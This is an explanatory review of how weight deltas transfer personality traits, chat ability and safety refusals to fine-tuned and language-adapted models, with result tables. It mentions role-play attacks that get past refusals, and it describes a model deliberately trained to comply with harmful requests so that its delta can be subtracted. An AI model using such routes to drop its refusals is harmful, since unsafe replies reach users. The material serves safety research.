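# Transferring Personality and Value Deltas to Fine-Tuned and Multilingual Versions of a Language Model

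## What a trait delta is and which models count as descendants

A trait delta is the difference in weights between a language model trained to show a personality trait or a value and the same model before that training. It contains one number for each weight and can be added to another model with the same architecture. If both models descend from the same base model, the second often takes on some of the trait without any training of its own. Researchers have moved skills between models in this way since 2022, and Big Five personality deltas followed in 2025. Researchers still only partly understand how much of a trait transfers and what makes a transfer fail.

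### Checkpoints, stages of training and a family tree

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that function. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024, has about eight billion. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and a checkpoint is a copy of all of them saved at one point in training. If two checkpoints have the same layout, we can subtract each weight in one from the corresponding weight in the other.

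Pretraining, the first stage, starts from random weights and adjusts them until the model predicts the next word well over a huge body of text. Meta's pretraining produced Llama-3.1-8B, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. Meta then trained this model on requests paired with good answers, a stage called instruction tuning, to produce Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because Meta published the weights, others could train them further. Some do domain tuning, which is training on material from one field or for one use, such as medicine or the speech of fictional characters. Others do continued pretraining, which goes back to next-word prediction on plain text, often a great deal of it and often in another language.

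The resulting models form a family tree, with Llama-3.1-8B at the top and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct below it. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) uses the Instruct model as its parent checkpoint, meaning the one from which both the trait-trained model and the model that receives the delta descend. The trait-trained models, for instance one for high and one for low extraversion, are on branches just below it. Neighbouring branches hold Llama-3.1-Korean-8B-Instruct, Llama3.1-8B-Chinese-Chat, a role-playing model and Llama-3.1-8B-Vision, which couples the language model to an image encoder. All of these models descend from the parent checkpoint, and whichever one receives a delta is the target model.

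A model can be related to the trait-trained models without being a descendant. If a laboratory trained the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on Korean text, the result would share an ancestor with the trait-trained models, and its weights would match theirs in number and layout. It would still fall outside the definition because it would not be derived from the Instruct checkpoint. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is not related to these models at all, since it comes from a separate pretraining run.

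Ancestry matters because the position of a weight means nothing by itself. Shuffling a network's hidden units (the intermediate values between input and output) and rearranging the connections to match doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks that start from different random weights will therefore end up with their units in unrelated orders, so it makes no sense to add entry 5,000 of one to entry 5,000 of the other. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, that models fine-tuned from a common checkpoint keep their units in the same order.

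The survey also gives a geometric reason. Models with a shared parent are usually linearly connected, meaning that loss, the measure of error that training reduces, stays low along the straight line between their weights. Song and Zheng quote a bound under which the loss at the midpoint of two such models exceeds the average of their losses by at most *L*/8 times the squared distance between them, where *L* limits how sharply the loss surface can curve. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as descendants drift apart. It does not strictly apply to trait transfer, which takes a step away from the target model instead of stopping halfway to another one, but it gives a reason to expect more trouble with descendants that have had a lot of further training.

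### What the subtraction captures

Write *P* for the weights of the parent checkpoint and *T* for those of the trait-trained model. The trait delta is then

*t* = *T* − *P*.

Sun and colleagues call this difference a personality vector. The subtraction doesn't separate the trait from anything else the training changed, so the content of the training text matters. They trained on 100,000 short dialogues from *BIG5-CHAT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). To make the dialogues, Li and colleagues trained one text generator per trait on 846,304 Facebook posts, each paired with personality scores for its author. They then had a language model write the second speaker's reply in 10,000 everyday social scenarios, while the generator shifted the probability of each next word toward the target trait. Every scenario received a high and a low reply for each of five traits.

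The team tested the generators by having a classifier predict the intended trait level of 1,000 of their posts. Its predictions matched the intended level 80.4% of the time, compared with 59.2% for posts that GPT-4o-mini wrote from instructions. This comparison somewhat favors the generators, because the classifier was trained on the same Facebook data as they were.

A model trained on the high-extraversion replies learns extraversion, but it also learns the style of someone answering a single remark in casual conversation. The low-extraversion model learns the same style, so comparing the two models isolates the trait better than comparing either one with the parent.

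### Task arithmetic

The arithmetic comes from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, which Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues published in December 2022. They fine-tuned a model on a task, subtracted the pretrained weights and called the difference a task vector. Adding several task vectors to the pretrained model could improve it on several tasks at once, and subtracting one made the model worse at that task. They also showed that if task A is to task B as task C is to task D, combining their task vectors as C + (B − A) can improve performance on D without any training data for D.

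These were sums of several deltas added to the parent. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing* (2025) writes the general case as the pretrained weights plus a sum of deltas, each multiplied by its own scaling coefficient. The 2023 chat vector applied the same idea to a chat model and its pretrained base, and trait deltas apply it to personality.

Adding several deltas to one model can lower its performance, as later papers measured. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) compared separate fine-tuned models with a single model made by task arithmetic. For T5-base, a small language model, the average score fell from 82.8 for the separate models to 73.2 for the merged one; for a large image model, it fell from 94.2 to 84.5. Combining fewer deltas can work better. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) added an instruction-following delta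 and a mathematics delta to the same 13-billion-weight parent. The result scored 66.34 on a test of school mathematics, slightly above the 64.22 of the mathematics model alone, and lost almost no ability to follow instructions. Adding a programming delta as well lowered the mathematics score to 58.45.

*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) offers an explanation of why adding deltas works. In models that handle images and text, it found that the crucial factor is weight disentanglement, which means that each delta changes the model's output on inputs from its own task and leaves other inputs more or less alone. Personality fits this explanation less well. A mathematics delta only needs to affect mathematics problems, but an extraverted model should sound extraverted on every subject, including those the descendant was trained on. On this account,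 we should expect some interference between a trait delta and a descendant's training, though the paper did not study personality.

### Adding to the descendant or rebuilding it

There are two ways of getting a trait delta into a descendant, and papers do not always make plain how much they differ. Let *D* be the weights of the finished descendant and *d* = *D* − *P* its own delta. Direct addition takes the descendant as it is and adds the scaled trait delta:

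*D* + *b* × *t*.

Rebuilding goes back to the parent and adds both deltas, each with its own coefficient:

*P* + *a* × *d* + *b* × *t*.

Sun and colleagues rebuilt their role-playing, Korean and vision models in this way, with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 1.4. Replacing *d* by *D* − *P* shows how the two procedures are related. The rebuilt model equals *D* + *b* × *t* − (1 − *a*) × *d*, which is direct addition with a share of the descendant's own training taken out again. The share is zero only when *a* = 1. A toy model with three weights makes the difference visible:

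| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, *P* | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| Trait-trained model, *T* | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Trait delta, *t* | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Korean descendant, *D* | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Descendant delta, *d* | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Direct addition, *b* = 1.4 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| Rebuilding, *a* = 0.6, *b* = 1.4 | 0.58 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| Rebuilding, *a* = 1, *b* = 1.4 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 1.06 |

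For the first weight, direct addition gives 0.40 + 1.4 × 0.10 = 0.54, and rebuilding gives 0.50 − 0.6 × 0.10 + 1.4 × 0.10 = 0.58. The trait training did not change the second weight, so direct addition leaves it at the Korean value of 0.10. Rebuilding moves it to −0.02 because it removes 40% of the change made by the Korean training.

If a rebuilt Korean model sounds more extraverted than the finished Korean model, part of the change may come from the rebuilt model being closer to the English-speaking parent, which has its own personality profile. The proper comparison is with *P* + 0.6 × *d*, the same rebuild without the trait. A low value of *a* may also remove some of the skill the descendant was trained for.

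### Thinning deltas with DaRE and TIES

Most entries of an ordinary fine-tuning delta are dispensable. Yu and colleagues showed this with DaRE ("drop and rescale"), which sets each entry to zero with probability *p* and multiplies the remaining ones by 1/(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.5, the trait delta in the table might become (0.00, 0.00, −0.20). Each entry keeps its value on average, since 0.10 becomes 0 half of the time and 0.20 the other half. The errors would damage a model with three weights, but a unit in a real model sums over thousands of entries, so they largely cancel. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% of the delta entries in models for mathematics and programming with little loss. They could drop 99% in a mathematics model with 70 billion weights, but not in its versions with 7 and 13 billion. Without the rescaling, results became noticeably worse once 30% or 40% of the entries were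 gone.

DaRE works only when a delta's entries are small, within about 0.002. Yu and colleagues showed this with WizardCoder-Python-13B, a programming model descended from Code Llama, which Meta had made by training Llama 2 on a further 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code-related text. The entries of WizardCoder's delta are mostly below 0.0002 relative to Code Llama but often above 0.01 relative to Llama 2. Dropping just 10% of the entries in the Llama 2 delta cut the score on a programming test from 63.41 to zero. Long continued pretraining in Korean or Chinese could well produce a delta of that size, so anyone who rebuilds such a descendant should hesitate to drop entries from its delta at random, even if doing so works for the trait delta.

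TIES, a method from Yadav and colleagues, handles deltas that push the same weight in opposite directions. It keeps the largest entries of each delta by magnitude and sets the rest to zero. In their tests, keeping the top 20% worked about as well as keeping them all. For each weight, TIES then adds up the remaining entries across deltas and takes the sign of the sum. It averages only the entries with that sign, scales the result, and adds it to the parent.

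Suppose we keep two entries from each delta in the table, leaving (0.10, 0.00, −0.10) for the trait and (0.00, 0.30, 0.20) for Korean. At the third weight, the Korean entry of 0.20 outweighs the trait entry of −0.10, so the merged delta is (0.10, 0.30, 0.20) and the trait loses one of its two entries. If we had first multiplied the Korean delta by 0.6 and the trait delta by 1.4, the sum at the third weight would have been 0.12 − 0.14 = −0.02, and the Korean entry would have been dropped instead. The coefficients therefore set the strength of each delta and can also determine which one is kept at a given weight.

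Signs cannot conflict when there is only one delta. For that reason, *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024), which uses TIES to merge a language model into a vision-language model, skips the sign step and only trims and adds. Adding one trait delta directly also avoids the conflict. Conflicts arise in rebuilding or in adding several traits together.

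### Measuring personality in a model

Psychologists commonly describe personality along five broad dimensions, the Big Five: openness (artistic, curious, original), conscientiousness (orderly, responsible, dependable), extraversion (talkative, assertive, energetic), agreeableness (good-natured, cooperative, trustful) and neuroticism, the opposite of being calm and not easily upset. *The Big-Five Trait Taxonomy* (John and Srivastava, 1999) traces these dimensions to dictionary words rather than a theory of the mind, starting with a list of almost 18,000 English terms for describing people that two psychologists compiled in 1936. Later researchers collected ratings of people on much shorter lists, and the ratings repeatedly fell into the same five groups.

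The Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44 short phrases, such as "Is talkative", with eight to ten for each dimension. People rate how well each phrase fits them, from 1 to 5. Some items are scored in reverse, according to the University of Salford's *Big Five Inventory (BFI)* page, so a 5 on "Tends to find fault with others" becomes a 1 for agreeableness. A BFI score is the average over a dimension's items. People's scores are fairly stable. John and Srivastava report an average correlation of 0.85 between tests taken three months apart.

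Questionnaires work less well on language models. In *INCHARACTER*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model playing Zhong Li, a refined video game character. When asked for a numerical rating, the model strongly disagreed that it values artistic experiences, and its openness score was 2.3. When asked the same thing as an open question, it wrote at length about art transcending reality, and its score was 3.7 or 3.9, depending on the scoring method. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) also reports that models' self-ratings disagree with their written responses to short real-life scenarios.

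Wang and colleagues therefore turn each item into an interview question and put it to the model in a fresh conversation. A second language model, the judge, can either convert each answer into a rating or read a batch of answers on one dimension and score that dimension directly. On 100 hand-labelled cases for each task, GPT-4 reached 71% accuracy with plain conversion and 89% with direct scoring, counting near misses as half right.

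Sun and colleagues used the interview format for their trait deltas. They gave GPT-4o a description of the dimension and the model's answers, and it returned a short analysis with a score from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("strongly"). Ten human raters scored a sample of 400 answers, and their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.92 on average, compared with 0.85 among the raters. A high correlation would not reveal a judge that scores everything half a point too high, but that error would cancel out in the difference between two of the judge's scores.

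The gap between high-trait and low-trait scores can also be used to measure how much of a trait survives a transfer. The retained range is this gap in the target model divided by the same gap in the source model. If the source models score 4.5 and 2.0 for extraversion and the target models 4.0 and 3.0, the gaps are 2.5 and 1.0 and the retained range is 0.4. The retained range does not show whether the loss occurred at the high or the low end. The scale also stops at 5, so a target model that scores 4.6 before any delta is added can rise by at most 0.4 points, however well the high-trait delta works.

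## Chat and safety behaviour added to language-adapted models, 2023 to 2026

The earliest evidence on adding behaviour to a model trained in another language comes from chat models. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) subtracted the weights of Meta's base model LLaMA-2 from those of LLaMA-2-chat. They then added the difference to LLaMA-2 models that had been further pretrained in Chinese or Korean.

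The subtraction was meant to avoid repeating an expensive stage of training. Meta had fine-tuned LLaMA-2-chat on example answers and then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers it towards the kind they prefer. Doing the same in Traditional Chinese would require new human judgments in that language, which the subtraction does not need.

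Write *B* for LLaMA-2, *C* for LLaMA-2-chat and *L* for the language-adapted model. The new model is

*L* + (*C* − *B*).

LLaMA-2 is the parent checkpoint of both other models, so this is direct addition with a scaling coefficient of 1. The sum can also be written as *C* + (*L* − *B*), the chat model plus a language delta. Adding the chat delta to the Chinese model therefore gives the same weights as adding the Chinese delta to the chat model, as long as both deltas are added at full strength.

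### Gains in Chinese and Korean

Huang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from news, Wikipedia, government reports, academic abstracts and other public sources. For fine-tuning, they used about 80,000 prompts with answers in Traditional Chinese, generated by GPT-4, plus some translation and summarisation data. They compared four ways of making a Chinese chat model: fine-tuning the resulting model, adding the chat vector to it, doing both, and putting LLaMA-2-chat through the same pretraining and fine-tuning. They repeated most of the comparison with Chinese-LLaMA, another group's model of the same size.

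The general quality test used the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, translated into Chinese. GPT-4 scored each answer out of 10, with its own answer counting as a 10. The safety test used 200 Chinese prompts from each of seven areas, including insults, crime and privacy, and GPT-3.5 labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

| Model | Vicuna score | Unsafe replies to insult prompts | Replies to safety prompts in Chinese |
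|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional Chinese LLaMA** | | | |
| Fine-tuned | 6.13 | 66.0% | 99.9% |
| LLaMA-2-chat, then pretrained and fine-tuned in Chinese | 6.46 | 13.0% | 99.9% |
| Chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 62.6% |
| Fine-tuned, plus chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 100% |
| **Chinese-LLaMA** | | | |
| Fine-tuned | 7.58 | 5.0% | 100% |
| Chat vector | 7.07 | 2.5% | 20.9% |
| Half the chat vector | 4.61 | 47.5% | 99.9% |
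| Fine-tuned, plus chat vector | 7.86 | 2.0% | 48.1% |
| Fine-tuned, plus half the chat vector | 7.89 | 1.5% | 100% |

The fine-tuned Traditional Chinese model answered fluently but gave unsafe replies to 132 of the 200 insult prompts (66.0%). Adding the vector reduced that to 15 (7.5%). The share of unsafe replies also fell from 37.5% to 2.5% on crime prompts and from 24.0% to 4.0% on prompts about unfairness and discrimination. One prompt asked how to get a bank password each time the system changed it. The fine-tuned model's reply suggested guessing by brute force. With the vector added, the reply stated that the model had no access to bank systems and recommended calling the bank.

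The order of the steps also mattered. LLaMA-2-chat started with safety training, but after Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning it still gave unsafe replies to 14.5% of the crime prompts. Further training seems to remove some of a chat model's safety, and adding the vector at the end avoids that. This advantage over the retrained chat model disappeared on 1,000 role-play attacks, which hide a harmful request in a role the model is asked to play. On these attacks, the fine-tuned model with the vector gave unsafe replies 32.1% of the time, compared with 31.3% for the retrained chat model and 46.6% for the fine-tuned model alone.

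The vector also preserved the model's English better than fine-tuning did. In a separate test with 7-billion-weight models, LLaMA-2-chat scored 7.91 on the English Vicuna questions. The Chinese model scored 1.64 after fine-tuning and 7.04 with the vector added instead. Huang and colleagues also report that the vector did not reduce the model's knowledge, but their evidence is weak. On a multiple-choice test in Traditional Chinese, the model scored 25.91% before the addition and 26.93% after it. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model had little measurable knowledge to lose.

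The Korean test used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. On the Vicuna questions, its fine-tuned version scored 4.15, while the version with the chat vector and no fine-tuning scored 6.08, with every answer in Korean. Huang and colleagues did not run the safety prompts in Korean, so the result concerns only helpfulness. They also tested Breeze, a Traditional Chinese model that MediaTek built on Mistral-7B rather than LLaMA-2. With half of Mistral's chat vector added, Breeze scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for MediaTek's own chat version.

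### Drift into the delta's source language

With the full vector added, Chinese-LLaMA replied in Chinese to only 20.9% of the safety prompts, and most of its other replies were in English. LLaMA-2-chat also tends to answer in English when prompted in Chinese. The difference between the chat model and its base includes this tendency as well as the tendency to refuse harmful requests, so adding the vector transfers both.

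Halving the vector raised the share of Chinese replies to 99.9%, but it also raised the share of unsafe replies from 2.5% to 47.5% on insult prompts, from zero to 28.5% on unfairness prompts, and from 0.5% to 17.0% on crime prompts. The Vicuna score fell from 7.07 to 4.61.

This trade-off between language and values arises because a single coefficient multiplies the whole delta, including the refusals. Turning the vector down to get rid of the English also weakens the safety training, so a Chinese speaker gets insults in Chinese instead of the English refusals that the full vector produces. The 2.5% figure also makes the full vector look somewhat better than it should. It pools replies in all languages, and about four in five were not in Chinese, so it is weak evidence of how safely the model behaves when it does answer in Chinese.

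The trade-off need not be this harsh in every model. Huang and colleagues tried only two coefficients, and a value between 0.5 and 1 might have kept most of the refusals in Chinese. With half the vector, the fine-tuned Chinese-LLaMA answered entirely in Chinese and gave unsafe replies to just 1.5% of the insult prompts. However, the rate was only 5.0% without the vector, so fine-tuning had already made the model mostly safe on these prompts. The fine-tuned Traditional Chinese model is better evidence, since it was very unsafe before the vector was added and did not drift into English even with the full vector.

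Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025), in *DIPLomA*, later tried nine coefficients between 0 and 1 on a Basque version of Llama-3.1-8B. They still found a conflict between instruction following and language quality, but it was milder than in the earlier work. The model followed instructions best at 1.0. Its Basque was best at 0.6, where 88 of 100 answers passed a check for grammar and natural phrasing, compared with 79 at 1.0.

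Their safety results follow the same pattern as the Chinese ones. Human raters judged 100 replies to harmful requests in Basque. Only 7 replies from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were safe, and only 5 from the Basque model fine-tuned on 261,000 translated instructions mixed with some English ones. With the chat vector, 55 were safe. GPT-4o rated 94 of the same model's English replies as safe, so a good part of the safety training did not carry over into Basque. Safe replies rose from 21 to 86 in Welsh and from 26 to 79 in Swahili. Those figures rely on machine-translated prompts and on GPT-4o as the judge, and in Basque GPT-4o had counted 62 safe replies where the human raters counted 55.

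Trait deltas could cause the same drift towards English. Sun and colleagues trained theirs on English dialogues and later added them to Korean and Chinese models, so it makes sense to check the language of the replies before interpreting a personality score. Comparing high-trait with low-trait models should largely cancel any pull towards English, as it does their shared conversational style. The chat vector has no opposite version that would allow the same comparison.

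### When the vocabularies differ

A model reads and writes tokens from a fixed list called its vocabulary. The embedding layer has one row of weights for each token, which the rest of the network takes as input. The output layer has one column of weights for each token, which is used to compute that token's probability. The sizes of both layers therefore depend on the size of the vocabulary.

Developers who adapt a model to a new language often add tokens to its vocabulary, because a vocabulary built mainly for English splits other scripts into small fragments. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024), Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues report that Amharic text takes 3.48 times as many steps with the standard vocabulary of Qwen2.5. They add 10,000 tokens for each language. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens, so its embedding layer grows to about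 138,000 rows. A chat vector from the original models has only about 128,000 rows, so it has no values to add to the new ones.

If the old rows had kept their positions, the vector could be added to them alone, but this would shift the old tokens and leave the new ones where they were. If the developers had built a new vocabulary from scratch, even the old rows would be unusable, because row 5,000 might stand for an English word in one model and a Korean syllable in the other. Hidden units in unrelated orders pose the same problem. Huang and colleagues therefore left out the embedding and output layers for Breeze and added the vector to all the other weights. The result was good, but they did not measure how the omission affected it, and they also halved the vector.

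The harm from leaving out the embedding and output layers probably comes from a handful of special tokens. Chat models use these tokens to mark where a turn begins and who is speaking, and chat training teaches the model how to respond to them. Omitting the two layers discards any changes that training made to the tokens' own weights. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested how much these weights matter in their own method, which copies them from the original chat model. Without the copying, the average score of their Llama 3.1 models on English school mathematics fell from 58% to 37%.

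### Adapting the chat model directly

ElChat starts from the chat model and needs no base model, so it can be used with models such as Phi-4, whose base version Microsoft has withheld for safety reasons. It first adds new tokens and continues pretraining on up to 250,000 plain-text documents in the target language, changing only the embedding and output layers and the two layers at each end of the network. This damages the model's chat ability, so the second step blends the changed layers with the originals, giving the original weights a 30% share in the outermost layers and 50% in the next ones. The third step copies the weights of the special tokens from the original chat model.

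ElChat's blending amounts to adding a language delta to the chat model with a coefficient of about 0.7 or 0.5, while the chat vector method adds both the language and chat deltas in full. ElChat therefore keeps less of the language training in order to protect the chat behaviour.

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the two methods in Amharic, Bengali, Burmese, Gujarati, Sinhala, Tamil and Telugu. The table gives percentages averaged over the seven languages. IFEval and GSM8K were in English. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as using or avoiding a certain word, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. TruthfulQA and ToxiGen were in the target languages. TruthfulQA tests whether a model chooses true answers over popular misconceptions, and ToxiGen tests whether it assigns higher probability to harmless sentences than to hateful ones.

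| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original chat model | 73 | 84 | 36 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat vector | 38 | 33 | 25 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ElChat | 47 | 58 | 37 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original chat model | 70 | 70 | 36 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat vector | 39 | 50 | 56 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ElChat | 54 | 70 | 56 | 16 |

ElChat kept more of the English chat ability than the chat vector did in both models, but the results in the target languages were closer. On mathematics problems translated into Bengali, the chat vector scored higher with Qwen2.5 (60% against 46%) and ElChat scored higher with Llama 3.1 (51% against 31%). The journal version of September 2025 adds the larger Qwen3-14B, where the gap in English was wider. On IFEval, the original chat model scored 65%, the ElChat versions 59% to 61%, and the chat vector versions 24% to 33%. The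 Amharic chat vector version scored 24%, below the 27% of the adapted base model with no vector.

The chat vector has the higher safety scores on ToxiGen, but these are weak evidence of better values. With Llama 3.1, the best score, 20%, came from the chat model after language training and before any blending, although that version had lost more than half of its IFEval score. ToxiGen scores seem to depend more on grasp of the language than on safety training. Neither test includes requests for harmful help, so the comparison does not show which method better preserves refusals, which Huang and colleagues had measured.

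The two groups also report different results for English. Huang and colleagues found that models given the chat vector kept most of their English ability, while those in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments lost about half of their IFEval score. The training text may explain part of the difference, because Yamaguchi and colleagues trained on the target language only, and a chat vector apparently cannot make up for English lost during language training. When Sarasua and colleagues left English out of the Basque pretraining, the finished model followed only 10% of English instructions, compared with 76% when a fifth of the text was English. Leaving English out hardly changed the Basque score, which was 70% instead of 72%.

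### Averaging or adding in full

In *Merge and Conquer*, Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026) asked whether an existing chat model can take on a new language. They trained base versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 on about 3.5 billion tokens of Basque, Galician, Catalan or Spanish, with a little English mixed in. They then combined each resulting model with the instruction-tuned model from the same family, either by averaging the weights or by task arithmetic. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on multiple-choice tests in each language and on IFEval in the same language.

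| Model and language | Tests: original | Tests: averaged | Tests: task arithmetic | IFEval: original | IFEval: averaged | IFEval: task arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 49.3 | 58.4 | 61.5 | 40.2 | 40.0 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Galician | 60.1 | 63.9 | 61.7 | 58.7 | 47.9 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Catalan | 61.6 | 64.0 | 63.6 | 52.0 | 47.0 | 42.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish | 68.2 | 68.9 | 67.6 | 63.8 | 50.1 | 54.6 |
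| Qwen3 8B, Basque | 44.1 | 55.8 | 55.7 | 54.1 | 43.4 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3 8B, Galician | 56.5 | 58.8 | 57.3 | 76.0 | 63.1 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, Catalan | 59.4 | 62.7 | 58.1 | 74.6 | 59.5 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, Spanish | 64.0 | 65.9 | 63.6 | 80.7 | 66.8 | 81.0 |

The language gains are largest in Basque, where the original models were weakest, and smallest in Spanish. Averaging lowered the IFEval score in every case, usually by 10 points or more, as we should expect if averaging dilutes the chat training along with everything else. Task arithmetic avoided the loss in Qwen3, but with Llama 3.1 it cut the Galician score from 58.7% to 35.0%. The languages, the training text and the arithmetic were the same for both families, and Valero and colleagues have no explanation for the difference. They conclude that one has to test each pairing of model and language.

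For Basque, at least, task arithmetic matched ordinary training on the multiple-choice tests and beat it on instruction following. The comparison model, a Llama 3.1 that learned Basque and instruction following together, scored 61.8% on the tests and 46.8% on IFEval. Task arithmetic also makes it easier to keep the model up to date, because the trained Basque base model can be combined with any later chat model from the same parent.

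Thinning the deltas was riskier. DaRE combined with TIES did about as well as plain task arithmetic on IFEval with Qwen3, but with Llama 3.1 in Spanish it scored 23.6%, against 54.6% for task arithmetic. Breadcrumbs, which removes both the smallest and the largest entries of a delta, ruined translation into Galician and Catalan in both model families. Both results fit the earlier finding that thinning works poorly on the large deltas that long pretraining produces. Even without thinning, task arithmetic failed once the coefficient on the language delta reached about 1.5. Sun and colleagues could use a coefficient of 1.4 for personality, probably because a trait delta is much smaller.

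Valero and colleagues did not test refusals, and IFEval checks only formal requirements such as keywords and punctuation. *BYOL* (2026) also merges a language-specific model into a general one and describes this as a way to preserve the general model's safety behaviour. The Chinese-LLaMA results are a reason to test safety separately from fluency, since half a chat vector was enough for fluent Chinese but far too little for safety.

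Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Efficient Path to Multilingual LLMs*, measured how adding the full chat vector affects performance in languages a model already supports. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3 billion tokens each of Hungarian, Serbian and Bengali. One version added the full chat vector to the trained base model. The other trained the chat model itself and averaged it with the original. Full addition had a higher average score in the new languages (71.7 against 70.1) but a lower one in English, Chinese, Spanish and French (79.2 against 81.4). The original chat model had scored 59.8 in the new languages and 82.3 in the old ones. With twice as much training text, full addition reached 73.0 in the new languages but fell to 77.9 in the old ones.

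Zhou and colleagues addressed this by no longer making the languages share all their weights. They made four copies of each feed-forward block, the part of the network that holds most of its weights, then froze one copy and trained the other three on the new languages. A small router picks two copies for each token. They added the original block's chat vector to all four copies, which it fits because they all began as that block. The model scored 75.0 in the new languages and 81.2 in the old ones, but it grew from 7.6 to 24.7 billion weights.

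## Safety, preference and style deltas added to fine-tuned models, 2024 to 2026

Fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals even when the training text is harmless and in English. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on five ordinary datasets: general instructions in English, Chinese and Hindi, programming exercises, and school mathematics. The original model gave unsafe replies to 2.2% of 550 harmful questions. The average rose to 22.2% after full fine-tuning and to 33.6% after LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. Their remedy, RESTA (Restoring Safety through Task Arithmetic), adds a safety delta to the fine-tuned model.

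### Building a safety delta from harmful training

The obvious safety delta would be the chat model minus its pretrained base, but that difference contains helpfulness as well as safety. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead trained the chat model to be harmful. They picked 100 harmful questions that a fine-tuned version had answered unsafely, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to answer such questions. This removes refusals and leaves most of the other chat training in place. If *P* is the chat model, *H* the harmful version and *D* a fine-tuned descendant, the repaired model is

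*D* + 0.5 × (*P* − *H*).

In other words, they made a trait delta for complying with harmful requests, *H* − *P*, and added it with a coefficient of −0.5. They used the same delta for all five fully fine-tuned descendants, and one made with LoRA for the LoRA versions. The table gives the results for full fine-tuning, in percent.

| Descendant | Unsafe replies: before | Unsafe replies: after | Task test | Task score: before | Task score: after |
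|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese instructions | 28.9 | 7.1 | XCOPA | 65.8 | 65.8 |
| Hindi instructions | 8.0 | 1.3 | XNLI | 43.2 | 43.0 |
| English instructions | 34.0 | 9.4 | COPA | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Programming | 27.0 | 3.9 | HumanEval | 18.3 | 17.7 |
| Mathematics | 12.9 | 1.8 | GSM8K | 31.4 | 31.8 |

COPA and XCOPA test whether a model can pick the more likely cause or effect of an event, XNLI tests whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another, and HumanEval tests whether it can write short programs. The loss on HumanEval is one problem out of 164. The LoRA versions lost at most 1.2 points on any of these tests, but they remained less safe, with 13.2% of replies unsafe on average.

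The 100 training questions came from the same 550 used for the test, which could inflate the method's results. It did about as well on HarmfulQA, a set of questions on other topics, where unsafe replies from the fully fine-tuned models fell from 10.6% to 1.5%, the original chat model's level. When Bhardwaj and colleagues used DaRE to drop 30% of each descendant's own delta before the addition, the average for the LoRA versions improved only slightly, from 13.2% to 12.2%.

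Later work also tries to reverse harmful training. *LSSF* (2026) adds only a low-rank part of the safety delta, made up of a few dominant directions of change in each weight matrix. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) takes its delta from an English Llama-3-8B that others had trained to stop refusing. It tests the delta on five versions of the model trained in other languages, including Japanese and Traditional Chinese.

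### Refusals in other languages

All the safety scores above come from English questions, even for the models fine-tuned on Chinese and Hindi. Bhardwaj and colleagues also translated the 550 questions into Chinese and Vietnamese and tested two models on them, one trained on Chinese instructions and the other on English instructions. The table averages the scores of these two models' LoRA versions.

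| Language of the questions | Original chat model | Fine-tuned | With safety delta | Share of the increase removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.2% | 34.6% | 14.3% | 63% |
| Vietnamese | 10.2% | 53.6% | 27.4% | 60% |
| Chinese | 15.3% | 55.1% | 37.8% | 44% |

A delta made from English examples removes a good part of the damage in other languages, but the models are still far from safe. More than a third of the replies to the Chinese questions remained harmful. The gap between English and Vietnamese is wider with full fine-tuning, where the delta removed 79% of the increase in harmful replies in English and 61% in Vietnamese. The published Chinese figures for full fine-tuning with the safety delta are identical to the corresponding Vietnamese LoRA figures, which looks like a copying error.

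The non-English descendants were also only lightly adapted to another language. Each was trained on about 50,000 examples in its new language and as many in English, whereas the Chinese models that received the chat vector had been trained on billions of tokens.

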